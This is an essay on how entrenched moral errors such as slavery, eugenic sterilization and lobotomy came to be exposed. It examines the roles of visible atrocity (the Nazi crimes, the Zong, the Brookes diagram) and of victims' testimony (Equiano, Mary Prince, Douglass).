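# How entrenched moral errors were exposed: catastrophe, testimony, protest and outcome data

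## What an entrenched moral error is, and three that were overturned

An entrenched moral error is a wrongful practice that a society's respected institutions accept and defend as right or harmless. Under chattel slavery, the law treats a person as property that an owner can sell or bequeath. Parliaments, churches and courts supported it for centuries. Eugenic sterilization is surgery, usually without valid consent, to prevent people whom officials judge hereditarily unfit from having children. The United States Supreme Court approved it. Lobotomy, which British doctors called leucotomy, is an operation that cuts connections of the brain's frontal lobes to treat mental illness. Its inventor won a Nobel Prize for it. Hardly anyone in authority defends any of these practices today.

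Historians and philosophers usually credit the change to some mix of visible atrocity, victims' testimony, organized protest and data on outcomes. A society that knows how much each contributed to exposing its earlier errors has some idea of what to protect. People have begun to ask AI systems moral questions, and it is unclear whether the old processes would still work in a society that did so routinely.

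### Why nothing sounds the alarm

With most wrongs, someone complains and someone else has the job of listening, as when a robbed shopkeeper calls the police. When a moral error is entrenched, both the complaining and the listening fail.

The people harmed lack moral standing or equal status. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell say a being has moral standing if it is a proper object of moral regard in its own right, though beings with standing may still rank higher or lower in status. Most contemporaries of enslaved people and asylum patients granted them some standing, and occasionally prosecuted the worst cruelty against them. But they lacked equal status, and without it they had little credibility. Courts in the American slave states refused to hear a Black witness against a white defendant. When a state board classed a woman as "feeble-minded", that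 classification took away her authority to dispute it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Victims may also lack words for the wrong. Buchanan and Powell give the example of sexual harassment, which victims could not clearly describe or organize against until people had invented the concept.

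When a moral error is entrenched, the experts a doubter would ask share it. Someone uneasy about lobotomy in 1945 would have consulted a psychiatrist, and someone uneasy about sterilization in 1927 a biologist or a judge. A second opinion would have helped less than one might expect, because the second expert had usually read the same textbooks. This is correlated error, in which many people make the same mistake because they share a source. *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* calls the background condition "normal morality", after the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers work within a framework they do not question.

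The experts' shared error may be partly factual. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, faulted practical ethics for neglecting how false factual beliefs subvert morality. Eugenics is a good example. A legislator with ordinary decent values who believed that "feeble-mindedness" was a simple inherited trait could vote for sterilization and think of it as public health.

### Williams's argument that we are probably doing it too

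If such errors give no warning, a society could be committing one now without knowing it. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argued that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, probably are. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or enslavement than to insult), large in scale, and the responsibility of many people. By his definition, the blame for American slavery extends to people who owned no slaves but bought slave-grown goods. His benchmark for scale is about a million victims a year, or something morally comparable. American slavery meets it, but American sterilization and lobotomy, which each had tens of thousands of victims over several decades, do not. Entrenched moral errors are therefore a broader category than Williams's catastrophes and presumably more common,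 so if his argument works for the larger wrongs, it works more easily for the smaller ones.

Williams gives two reasons. The inductive one is that nearly every other society has had grave moral blind spots while thinking well of itself. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. We are in much the same position, since we can see how far we have come but not how far we have to go. Williams admits that he is no historian and that his claim about the sincerity of past wrongdoers is largely his own impression. An opponent could object that societies learn, so later ones should err less. Williams answers that the first generation to get everything right will most likely have had parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. That is a good reply to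 anyone who thinks the work is finished, but it leaves open how fast the errors decline.

The disjunctive reason, which does not depend on historical evidence, is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms them, what else it owes them, how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to respond to injustice, which evils it may leave alone, or what it owes to future people. On most of these matters it can err in opposite directions, for instance by punishing too much or too little. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophic. The chance that none of them is catastrophic is then 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

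That figure assumes that the errors are independent. Williams calls it conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude one another, and he is right that this raises the risk. If all 15 excluded one another, the chance of a clean record would fall to 25%. But errors can also have a common root, such as a mistaken view of who counts. If the 15 practices were either all innocent or all catastrophic, the chance of a clean record would be 95%. The expected number of errors is 0.75 in every case. A common root therefore makes a society less likely to be in error at all, but much worse off if it is, because it makes many errors at once.

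Williams also allows for errors that nobody has raised. His example, in a footnote, is that each human head might contain a second, subordinate consciousness in one half of the brain, taking orders from the other. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, notes that the subordinate side would be able to express itself only in rare patients and special experiments. The hypothesis is fanciful, but it is a good illustration of a wrong that no one complains about.

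Williams thinks that guarding against each possible error separately does not work, because the precautions conflict and nobody can take precautions against a mistake that nobody has thought of. He recommends getting better at two general tasks, recognizing wrongdoing and then changing course, and he would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed them up. He calls for better education, media and debate, but leaves it to others to work out in detail how people come to recognize wrongdoing. The obvious place to look for that detail is the record of errors that people did come to recognize.

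### Three chronologies

Slavery existed for millennia, and *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) repeats the historian Drescher's phrase for it, "the perennial institution." Its Atlantic form began in the early sixteenth century, and over some 350 years traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships for the Americas. There were scattered early objections, such as a protest signed by Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, in 1688, but Britain had no organized national campaign until 1787. Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, and the United States banned the import of slaves starting in 1808. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 took effect in most of the British Empire in August 1834 and covered about 800,000 people, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. In the United States the enslaved population kept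 growing, to nearly four million at the census of 1860. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery there in December 1865, after four years of civil war.

Eugenic sterilization has a much shorter history. Indiana passed the first compulsory law in 1907. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*, and more than thirty states eventually had such laws. Surgeons sterilized between 60,000 and 70,000 people under them, about 20,000 of them in California. Denmark passed a sterilization law in 1929 and Sweden in 1934. Germany's law of July 1933 led to around 400,000 sterilizations by 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involuntary eugenic sterilizations did not officially end in some American states until the 1970s.

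Of the three practices, lobotomy came and went fastest. In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz had a surgeon in Lisbon operate on the first patient, and he published his results the next year. Walter Freeman and James Watts performed the first American operation in Washington in September 1936. In 1946 Freeman began using a quicker method that went in through the eye socket and needed no operating theatre. Moniz received the Nobel Prize in 1949, and the Soviet Union banned the operation the next year. American doctors lobotomized perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 people in all, and doctors in England and Wales more than 10,000 between 1942 and 1954. The number of operations fell steeply from the mid-1950s, and Freeman operated for the last time in 1967.

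### Exposure and ending

Exposure is the point at which bystanders, beneficiaries and officials widely recognize a practice as wrong. The definition leaves out the enslaved, for example, because they hardly needed to be shown that slavery was wrong. A practice can end before or after its exposure. Williams similarly distinguishes recognizing a wrong from correcting it, and warns that preparing to correct itself does not make a society blameless.

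In the American South, an army and a constitutional amendment ended slavery over the objections of most white people there, who did not yet think it wrong. Eugenics, by contrast, lost its reputation before sterilization ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that after the Second World War the word "eugenic" was so closely tied to Nazi Germany that eugenics societies changed their names. Surgeons in several American states still performed sterilizations for another generation. In most countries, hospitals gradually stopped performing lobotomies without a ban, and much of the procedure's present reputation seems to have developed afterwards.

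A practice can also end without anyone recognizing that it was wrong. Buchanan and Powell cite the edict of 212 CE, in which the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to free men across the empire. This was an improvement, but if he wanted taxes and recruits, as some historians surmise, it involved no new understanding of equality. Treating the date of a law as the date of a moral discovery can therefore be a mistake.

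### What hindsight does to these histories

People chose these three cases as examples because the errors ended, so the list cannot include errors that no one ever exposed. The cases can therefore show how a mechanism succeeded, but they provide very little evidence about how often it fails. The selection is also geographically narrow. Albersmeier (2022) observes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that philosophers cite abolition in Britain and the United States more than any other example, but often leave out abolition in other countries.

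Hindsight also makes the outcome look inevitable. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which Williams discusses as a warning. If enough states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Four years later, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Knowing this, a historian can easily see the 1850s as a moral argument that one side was winning, but few people living then could have been so sure.

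Moral appeals may also get too much credit for these changes, because campaigners on the winning side wrote many of the first histories, and stories about conscience are more satisfying than stories about prices or new drugs. Buchanan and Powell think that moral appeals played a significant part in abolition, while granting that each of the changes they list had several causes. That is a reasonable starting position, but "a significant part" covers a very wide range, and most of the work is in determining how large the part was.

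Buchanan and Powell start with developments that most people already accept as progress and generalize from them. *Moral progress*, a survey of the field by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), reports the objection that this method uncritically presupposes the status quo and may even reinforce it. The objection has force against a general theory of progress, but much less against an inquiry into how people came to reject slavery, eugenic sterilization and lobotomy, because the judgment that these were wrong is about as secure as moral judgments get.

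People can agree on that verdict without agreeing on what moral facts are. Williams is a moral realist, who holds that people can be objectively wrong about right and wrong however sincere they are. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer argues that moral progress is real but denies that it requires any facts independent of human minds. Some practitioners of lobotomy had desperate patients and no effective drug to give them, so the verdict applies to the practice as hospitals ran it, with wide use on thin evidence in people who often could not consent or refuse.

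### Four mechanisms and three questions

A mechanism of exposure is a process that produces a sign of wrongdoing, carries it to people who can act, and moves them to act. Visible atrocity is harm so extreme and public that it discredits the practice or the ideas behind it. Testimony is a first-person account by someone subjected to the practice. Protest ranges from petitions and boycotts to armed revolt. Outcome data are systematic figures on what a practice does to the people it affects or to society. Their value depends heavily on the endpoint, which is the result a study measures, such as discharge from hospital.

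The definition raises three questions about each mechanism: what sign does it produce, who receives the sign, and what makes them act? Williams gives an example that shows why the sign, the recipient and the motive are all necessary. Suppose that a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make a net that spares them. This helps no dolphins until the three combine what they know and the result reaches the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. Someone must also want to change the nets. In 1860 a cotton planter in Mississippi had more first-hand evidence of what slavery did to people than most readers in Boston, but he had a strong financial reason to keep it in place.

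## Visible atrocity: what the Nazi crimes changed about eugenics

The Nazi crimes largely discredited the word "eugenics", but they did much less to stop eugenic sterilization. In the usual account, eugenics ended in 1945, when Allied troops opened the camps, newspapers printed the photographs, and respectable people saw where plans to breed a better population had led. But sterilizations continued in parts of the United States and Scandinavia into the 1970s, and North Carolina performed most of its operations after the war.

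### The German law and the killing of patients

Germany's Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring, passed on 14 July 1933, authorized the sterilization of people with "mental deficiency", schizophrenia, manic depression, epilepsy, Huntington's chorea, blindness, deafness or severe deformity if doctors judged the condition hereditary. It also covered severe alcoholism. A hereditary health court of two doctors and a lawyer decided each case, and officials could carry out its order by force. Nearly 4,000 people appealed in the first year, and 3,559 of the appeals failed. Weindling's *Too Little, Too Late Compensation for Victims of Coerced Sterilization* reports more than 400,000 orders from these courts by 1945 and roughly 350,000 people sterilized.

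Much of the Nazi sterilization law came from elsewhere. Prussian officials had drafted a sterilization bill in 1932, before Hitler took power. According to Weindling, the Nazis took it over and added compulsion, a feature of American statutes since Indiana's in 1907. *And the North Carolina Morons Lived* (Wilds, 2019) recounts that the drafters also used a model statute by Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a privately funded research centre in New York State. Laughlin had written it in 1922 to help American states pass laws that courts would not strike down. The Germans also read booklets from the Human Betterment Foundation, a Californian group that promoted sterilization, for evidence that it worked. Paul Popenoe, one of the booklets' writers, judged the German law better drafted than most American ones.

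Germany differed most obviously in scale. Between 1934 and 1939 its surgeons sterilized about 75 to 80 people a year for every 100,000 residents. The sociologist Kaelber, in *Eugenics*, compares this with 18 in Delaware at the height of that state's programme. The *New York Times* covered the German programme in detail even before it took effect, but Americans who supported sterilization at home had little reason to be shocked by it. Some people did turn against it before the war. In 1939 the Carnegie Institution closed Laughlin's office, partly because it disapproved of Nazi policy, though Wilds also mentions growing evidence that his methods were unsound.

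The killing of patients began in 1939. That autumn Hitler signed a note, backdated to 1 September, authorizing his physician Karl Brandt and the party official Philipp Bouhler to have "incurable" patients killed. Doctors in the programme, later known as T4, killed patients with gas, injections and starvation, and some of its staff went on to run extermination camps in occupied Poland. The central programme stopped in August 1941 after Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, led protests against it, but hospital doctors continued killing patients until the end of the war. Weindling estimates 220,000 victims, and counts that include more of occupied Europe reach 300,000.

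What the Nazi killings could reveal about sterilization depends on how closely the two were connected. Weindling writes that sterilization was arguably a key stage on a slippery slope. A diagnosis of schizophrenia often led to both, and killings rose in 1940 as sterilizations fell. But a labour shortage had already begun to reduce sterilizations in the late 1930s. Doctors in annexed Austria sterilized proportionately few people and killed many, so killing evidently did not require years of practice at sterilization. Sweden and the American states also sterilized people for decades without moving on to murder. The superintendent of an American asylum could therefore say, with some justice, that his state's law had led to nothing of the kind.

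### What the trials judged

American prosecutors tried twenty physicians and three SS administrators in the Doctors' Trial at Nuremberg between December 1946 and August 1947. Sterilization came up mostly through experiments on camp prisoners, which were meant to find a way to sterilize whole populations cheaply. At Auschwitz, Horst Schumann had exposed men's testicles to X-rays and then had them removed to measure the effect, and Carl Clauberg had injected a caustic fluid into women to seal their Fallopian tubes. The trial transcripts published by Harvard Law School include letters between SS officials about sterilizing prisoners with a plant extract.

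The ordinary work of the hereditary health courts got much less attention. Prosecutors had collected 26 letters from people whom those courts had ordered sterilized, including a sixteen-year-old girl. But Weindling finds that the Allied prosecution saw nothing inherently criminal in earlier eugenics programmes. Its chief medical expert, the neurologist Leo Alexander, had signed a 1936 report by American neurologists that rejected sterilization for "immorality" or "character defect" and recommended stricter medical grounds in other cases.

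According to *Nuremberg Documents* (2009), Karl Brandt's lawyer cited Laughlin's 1914 proposal to sterilize fifteen million Americans and quoted a translation of *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court decision that had upheld Virginia's sterilization law. Other defendants also cited the decision. Any American prosecutor who called the German law a crime in itself would have had to explain why the same principle was still good law in the United States. The historian Marrus, in *The Nuremberg Doctors' Trial in Historical Context*, criticizes the trial for missing the chance to define the principal crimes of German physicians and set them in a wider context. In the later trial of Nazi judges and lawyers, prosecutors listed sterilization among the persecutions the defendants had supported, as Famous Trials reports, but there too it was one item among many graver ones.

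The occupying powers could not agree about the Nazi sterilization law. Only the Soviet authorities abolished it, in January 1946, as a crime against humanity. They tried several doctors and officials at Schwerin that November, but a higher court later reduced or quashed the sentences. The British left the law formally valid but did not apply it, because they thought this would let victims claim for abuses. Ernst Rüdin, the psychiatrist who had largely set the law's medical scope, was held in American custody before a denazification tribunal classed him as a mere "follower".

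West German officials came to regard the 1933 law as comparable to the American, Canadian and Scandinavian ones. In 1961 a committee of the West German parliament found that it had accorded with the rule of law, so its victims could not receive compensation as people persecuted by the Nazis (Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, 2022). Using the American laws to help justify the German one was circular, because the German drafters had borrowed from them. Parliament did not declare the 1933 law constitutionally invalid until 2007.

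### The operations after 1945

The figures below show no general, sharp drop in eugenic sterilizations in the late 1940s. We would expect one if revulsion at the Nazis had stopped the practice. The national totals come from Weindling and the state totals from WFAE (2011), a public radio station in North Carolina.

| Place | Years | People sterilized | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1934–45 | about 350,000 | before 1940 |
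| California | 1909–63 | 20,108 | 1930s and 1940s |
| North Carolina | 1929–73 | about 7,600 | after 1945, with a peak in 1950–52 |
| Sweden | 1935–75 | about 63,000 | numbers fell from the 1950s |
| Japan | 1941–45, 1949–70 | 435, then about 14,000 | after the war |

North Carolina has the best yearly record of sterilizations. Kaelber's *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina* describes a slow start after 1929, a steady rise from about 1938 and a peak of 704 operations in the two years from 1950 to 1952. The average between 1950 and 1963 was about 300 a year. The state still sterilized about 250 people in 1963, and six in 1973. A 1951 newspaper item preserved by DigitalNC reports that in February, more than three years after the judgment in the Doctors' Trial, the state's Eugenics Board authorized 42 operations, a record for one month.

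The people being sterilized also changed. The share living outside institutions rose from less than a quarter in 1937–51 to three-quarters in 1952–66, because North Carolina allowed social workers to petition for the sterilization of people living at home. The Black share rose from 23% in the 1930s and 1940s to 64% in 1964–66, as officials came to see the operation as a way to reduce welfare payments. Numbers also varied widely between counties. The North Carolina Department of Administration's *Peak of Eugenics Program in North Carolina July 1946* lists 485 operations between 1946 and 1968 for Mecklenburg County, and 167 for Guilford County, which had nearly as many inhabitants. News of the Nazi crimes had reached both counties equally, so local officials were probably responsible for most of the difference.

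North Carolina was an exception to a general decline, and Kaelber names Georgia and Iowa as others. Most states ended their programmes between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s. Scholars disagree about the national trend. University of Vermont's *Post-World War II* describes a gradual fall in reported sterilizations after 1945, to about 400 a year by 1970. In *Who Were Sterilized by the State?* (Cambridge University Press, 2013), a summary of their book *Sterilized by the State*, the political scientists Randall Hansen and Desmond King maintain that eugenic sterilization increased after the war.

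The accounts may disagree partly because they count different things. The usual national total for sterilizations under the eugenic laws rests on a final figure of 63,678 from the Human Betterment Association, a private group that promoted sterilization and stopped counting in 1963. After that, a large and poorly documented practice grew up outside those laws. A federal judge found in 1974 that federally funded programmes had recently been sterilizing 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year, according to INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper. Many of them presumably wanted the operation, but the judge found that officials had improperly pressed an "indefinite number" by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits. Nobody knows how many, but even 5% of the lower estimate would be 5,000 people a year, more than ten times the number under the old laws.

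Abroad, Japan fits the usual story least well. Its parliament passed a new eugenic law in 1948, under which doctors sterilized some thirty times as many people as they had during the war. Sweden's total is harder to interpret because it includes operations that people chose freely. TheCollector's *Eugenics after the Nazis?* reports that numbers there dropped in the 1950s and that negotiated agreement often replaced coercion, though the line between the two was not always clear. When the Swedish figures made international news in the 1990s, many people were surprised to find eugenics in a social democracy. *Eugenics and Human Rights* attributes their surprise to the strong association between eugenics and the Nazis.

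The Nazi crimes still mattered. Wilds thinks that eugenics' association with them led many states to end their programmes, and without it the decline might well have come later. But the decline took ten or fifteen years, so many other causes could have contributed. The University of Vermont page suggests the civil rights and women's movements, Holocaust studies, and above all the parents of disabled children, who campaigned for their acceptance. Holocaust studies belong on that list because scholars had to work out how the camps were connected to American laws, and the first histories of American eugenics appeared only in the 1960s.

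### How the advocates changed their language

Hansen and King attribute the survival of sterilization largely to its advocates' skill. In their account, the first justification was eugenic, to prevent the "feebleminded" from lowering the nation's intelligence. Later advocates argued that sterilization would reduce welfare dependency or slow world population growth. Each time, experts predicted disaster and asked for human rights to give way. According to the Munk School at the University of Toronto, which hosted Hansen's research, the book uses archives to show how superintendents of homes for the "feeble-minded" also repositioned themselves after 1945 to avoid association with the Nazis. TheCollector adds that eugenicists began to speak of rights, including those of the unborn child, when calls to "better the race" were no longer well received.

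The Human Betterment League of North Carolina, which wealthy residents of Winston-Salem founded in 1947, is a good example. Its advertisement in a student newspaper recommended "selective sterilization" as a safe procedure that protected children from being born to "insane or feebleminded parents". The League targeted the same people as eugenicists had in the 1920s, but it now presented sterilization as a kindness to children. By 1957 it had sent out more than 575,000 pieces of mail, according to the University of Vermont's *North Carolina*. Its president, the geneticist C. Nash Herndon, also led the American Eugenics Society from 1953 to 1955.

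INDY Week's *Powerful people behind eugenics movement* reports that the state's sterilizations declined after the war and rose again once the League existed, and Wilds credits the League with reviving the programme. The timing fits, but by then the state also had money again after the Depression, and more Black families were receiving welfare, which brought them to the notice of social workers. Wilds notes that another historian, Johanna Schoen, attributes the increase to Ellen Winston, the state's welfare commissioner. Winston served on the Eugenics Board for almost twenty years and then became the first United States Commissioner of Welfare in 1963, which suggests how little stigma there was.

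National leaders of the movement made a point of condemning the Nazis. Post-war biology textbooks opened their discussion of "modern eugenics" by repudiating the racism and false assumptions of the "old" kind. Frederick Osborn, a leading American eugenicist, wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1969 that modern eugenics was "little interested in authoritarian controls". Some of this was sincere. Reform eugenicists had accepted since the 1930s that environment as well as heredity caused mental disability, and they spoke of improving the "population" instead of the "race". *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) dates the argument that sterilization protected vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy to the late 1930s, so not all of the new language was a response to the camps.

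Others still used the language of the 1930s. In 1964 the superintendent of Delaware State Hospital wrote in a letter, quoted by INDY Week, that "consent is not considered necessary since this is a public health problem".

The Nazi example may even have protected the milder programmes. People who pictured eugenics as SS doctors and gas chambers might not recognise it in a board of officials in Raleigh reading case files. Leading Scandinavian scientists argued publicly that their laws differed fundamentally from the Nazi ones and therefore needed no reform. The difference was real, but it had no bearing on whether a Swedish or American woman had consented. Few people had reason to raise the issue. NCpedia attributes the near absence of opposition in North Carolina to the fact that the programme affected only people with little public influence.

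### The Zong and the Brookes

British campaigners against the slave trade had faced a similar problem and handled it better. Over several days from late November 1781, the crew of the *Zong*, a slave ship owned by a Liverpool syndicate, killed about 130 captive Africans by throwing them into the sea. The ship had missed Jamaica through a navigational error, and the crew later claimed that the water was running out. The owners then asked their insurers for £30 for each person killed, arguing that the crew had to sacrifice part of the cargo to save the rest.

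The public might never have heard of the killings if the insurers had not refused to pay. The case reached a London jury in March 1783 as a commercial dispute, and the jury found for the owners. When the insurers asked for a new trial, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, remarked that the jury had treated the case as though horses had gone overboard. He and his colleagues granted the request, partly because of evidence that rain had fallen before the last killings, but no record of a second trial survives. Both sides accepted that the crew had deliberately drowned people, and the legal question was who should bear the loss.

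The public came to see the killings as an atrocity because a few people insisted on calling them murder. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man living in London, brought the news to Granville Sharp, who had fought earlier court cases over slavery. Sharp hired a shorthand writer to record the hearing and sent the account to the Admiralty with a demand for prosecution. The Admiralty did nothing, but the story spread among clergymen and Quakers. It shocked Peter Peckard, who set the 1785 Latin essay question at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson won the prize and became the campaign's chief investigator. Evidence of the killings existed in 1781, but the first people to receive it treated it as an insurance claim. Only several years later did other readers begin to organize in response.

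Defenders of the trade could still dismiss the *Zong* as the work of one bad captain, but the diagram of the *Brookes* was much harder to dismiss. Abolitionists in Plymouth first published it around the start of 1789, and the London committee soon issued a fuller version. It was a plan of a real Liverpool slave ship, based on measurements taken for the government, with rows of small human figures on the decks. Each man had a space six feet long and sixteen inches wide. The London version showed 482 figures. An act of 1788 allowed the *Brookes* to carry 454 people, and on an earlier voyage she had carried 609.

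The print showed conditions only slightly more crowded than the law allowed, and less crowded than the ship's own past practice. It depicted the usual way of packing a slave ship, with no killing. Clarkson, who was not a neutral witness, recalled that it instantly horrified everyone who saw it. The committee printed thousands of copies, which people hung on their walls. Later critics have objected that the figures are passive and nearly identical, so the viewer pities Africans without seeing any of them as an individual. That criticism is fair, but the same features may partly explain why the print worked on a British public that was more ready to pity Africans than to listen to them.

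The *Brookes* diagram showed the public the routine conditions on a slave ship. The Nuremberg prosecutors mostly failed to make sterilization visible in the same way, and no similar print showed an ordinary afternoon's business at the Eugenics Board. It is hard to estimate how much the diagram contributed to abolition, because it was one tool of a large campaign. Parliament voted down a bill to end the trade in 1791, by 163 to 88, and did not pass one until 1807, eighteen years after the diagram had horrified the public.

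### What a photograph can do

Researchers can now measure public reactions directly, at least when people respond by donating. On 2 September 2015 a Syrian toddler, Alan Kurdi, drowned while his family was trying to reach Greece, and a photograph of his body on a Turkish beach spread worldwide. *Iconic Photographs and the Ebb and Flow of Empathic Response to Humanitarian Disasters* (Slovic, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2017) examined internet searches and gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. In the week after the photograph appeared, the average number of daily donations was more than a hundred times that of the week before. Most of this increase disappeared within about six weeks. The number of people signing up to give monthly also rose about tenfold, and that increase lasted longer.

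This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and other things happened that week, including the opening of the German border to refugees stuck in Hungary. Still, the jump was so large and sudden that the photograph and the coverage around it very likely caused most of it. The war had already killed some 250,000 people without causing a comparable jump.

Psychologists have usually explained such reactions by the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one specific person than to many anonymous ones. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiment, in which people received five dollars for filling in a survey and were then invited to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions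 gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the girl's appeal.

This result has not held up well. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons, *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, found an average correlation of only 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the Rokia experiment online with about 1,000 participants and found no detectable difference between responses to the girl and responses to the statistics. Feldman and other colleagues also failed to reproduce an older finding that people give more for one identified sick child than for a group of eight.

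The failed replications cast doubt on the explanation for the Swedish donations, not on the donations themselves. Lee and Feeley found a clearer effect for a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for the situation, a description that fits Alan Kurdi. But participants in such experiments are paid to sit alone and read a charity's paragraph about a stranger, whereas millions of people saw Kurdi's picture on the same day and talked about it, with a refugee crisis already in the headlines and a fund ready to take their money. The hundredfold response probably depended on those conditions at least as much as on his being one child with a name.

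Policy also changed, becoming more generous in Britain and stricter in Sweden. On the day Alan Kurdi died, the British prime minister, David Cameron, argued that taking in more and more refugees was no solution. Five days later he promised to admit 20,000 Syrians over five years. In Sweden, where donations had risen steeply, the number of people seeking asylum kept growing through the autumn. On 24 November, less than twelve weeks after the photograph appeared, the Swedish government announced that it would cut its asylum rules to the minimum European law required.

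## Testimony: what victims' accounts did

The diagram of the *Brookes* showed how traders packed captives into a ship, but not what any captive thought of it. In the spring of 1789, a few months after the first version of the diagram appeared, Olaudah Equiano, who had brought the news of the *Zong* to Granville Sharp, published his own testimony as a book in London. He said he had made the crossing as a child.

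Testimony can expose a moral error only if the victim survives able to speak and has a channel, such as a publisher or a court. The audience must also believe the account and get something new from it. Some former slaves met all these conditions while slavery was still legal. Most survivors of eugenic sterilization were heard only decades after the operations had stopped, and lobotomy patients were almost never heard until the operation had fallen out of use.

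### Surviving and finding a channel

The best-known slave narratives came from people who had got away from their owners. Equiano bought his freedom in 1766 with money he had made by trading on the side. Mary Prince's owners took her from Antigua to London in 1828, and she walked out of their house there. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838. People cutting cane in Jamaica or picking cotton in Mississippi rarely had such a chance, so the published accounts came from people who were lucky in at least this respect. Those who did get away could still report on others. *The History of Mary Prince, a West Indian Slave* describes Hetty, a fellow slave in Bermuda who died after a severe beating and a stillbirth and left no account of her own.

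Olaudah Equiano organized the publication of his own book, *The Interesting Narrative of the Life of Olaudah Equiano*. He addressed it to both Houses of Parliament and printed a list of the subscribers who had paid for copies in advance. The first edition had 311, headed by a royal prince. According to the University of Virginia, the list served partly as a petition against the slave trade and eventually grew to more than a thousand names. The book went through nine editions in his lifetime. He travelled around Britain and Ireland selling it, and Broadview Press' *Olaudah Equiano* (2021) describes him as quite well-to-do in his later years.

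Prince had a harder time. When she left her owner, John Wood, the only people she knew in England were some Moravian missionaries, and she lodged with the man who cleaned the Woods' shoes. A woman named Hill told her about the Anti-Slavery Society, whose lawyers found that she was free in England but would become Wood's slave again if she went home to her husband in Antigua. Wood refused to free her at any price. In 1829 a member of Parliament presented a petition about her case, without result. That December Thomas Pringle, the society's secretary, hired her as a servant. She suggested the book, so that people in England might hear "what a slave had felt and suffered". She dictated it to Susanna Strickland, a guest of the Pringles, and Pringle published it in January 1831. It went through three editions that year, including a cheap edition that anti-slavery associations could buy in bulk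 at sixpence a copy.

Editing altered this testimony. Pringle acknowledged that he had published a "pruned" version of Mary Prince's words, though he insisted that it left out no important fact. Cournil's *La construction d'un discours antiabolitionniste britannique dans les années 1830* reports Jessica Allen's objection that repetition in Creole speech can carry emphasis or humour. An editor who cuts it to tidy the text removes some of the meaning.

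Douglass wrote his own book. He had lectured for abolitionist societies since 1841, and in 1845 the Anti-Slavery Office in Boston published his *Narrative*.

### Being believed

Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice helps explain why these books came with so many supporting documents. It requires prejudice in the hearer, so an innocent mistake about whom to trust does not count. Her main example is the white jury in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which convicts a Black man, Tom Robinson, although the evidence shows that the accusation is false. The jurors wrong him as a person with knowledge to give, and they also lose that knowledge. Prejudice can also prevent people like him from being asked at all. Coffee (2020), in *A Radical Revolution in Thought*, draws from Douglass the related point that people without social standing have no effective voice of their own and depend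 on others to take a sympathetic view.

Sympathetic people vouched for the victims in writing. Equiano carried letters of recommendation from town to town and printed some of them in his book. One, written in Belfast on Christmas Day 1791, introduced him as "an enlightened African, of good sense, agreeable manners". Pringle assembled something closer to a legal file. He questioned Prince on every fact and had Joseph Phillips, a white man who had once been Wood's clerk, check the part about Antigua. It helped Pringle that Wood had once signed a public testimonial to Phillips's good character. Pringle also printed a reference from one of Prince's employers and added his own, based on the fourteen months she had lived in his house. He printed a letter in which Wood accused her of ingratitude and immorality, and answered it point by point.

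Readers still wanted more evidence. A ladies' society in Birmingham asked about marks on Prince's body, so Pringle's wife and three other women examined her and signed a statement that floggings had scarred her whole back.

Some of this checking was reasonable, because Prince was accusing identifiable people of cruelty and could be mistaken. When a clergyman in Antigua disputed her account of his rules for admitting slaves to Sunday school, she conceded she might have misunderstood him. But it was unfair that her opponent had to prove much less. Wood's accusations, backed by his West Indian friends and a few letters from Antigua, were enough to win over the merchant negotiating for her, and the member who presented her petition agreed to say nothing in Parliament about Wood's conduct. Pringle seems to have understood the problem, because he added an argument that did not depend on her credibility.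 He wrote that even if she had lied about everything, Wood had still refused every offer for her freedom and so kept her from going home safely.

Douglass recalled in his 1855 autobiography that he spoke so well that audiences began to doubt he had ever been a slave. White colleagues advised him to keep a little plantation speech and leave the philosophy to them. He answered the doubters in his 1845 *Narrative* by naming his owners and the places where he had lived. This made it easier for slave-catchers to find him, and he left for Britain that summer. The white abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips vouched for him at the front of the *Narrative*, while James McCune Smith, a Black physician, wrote the introduction to the 1855 book.

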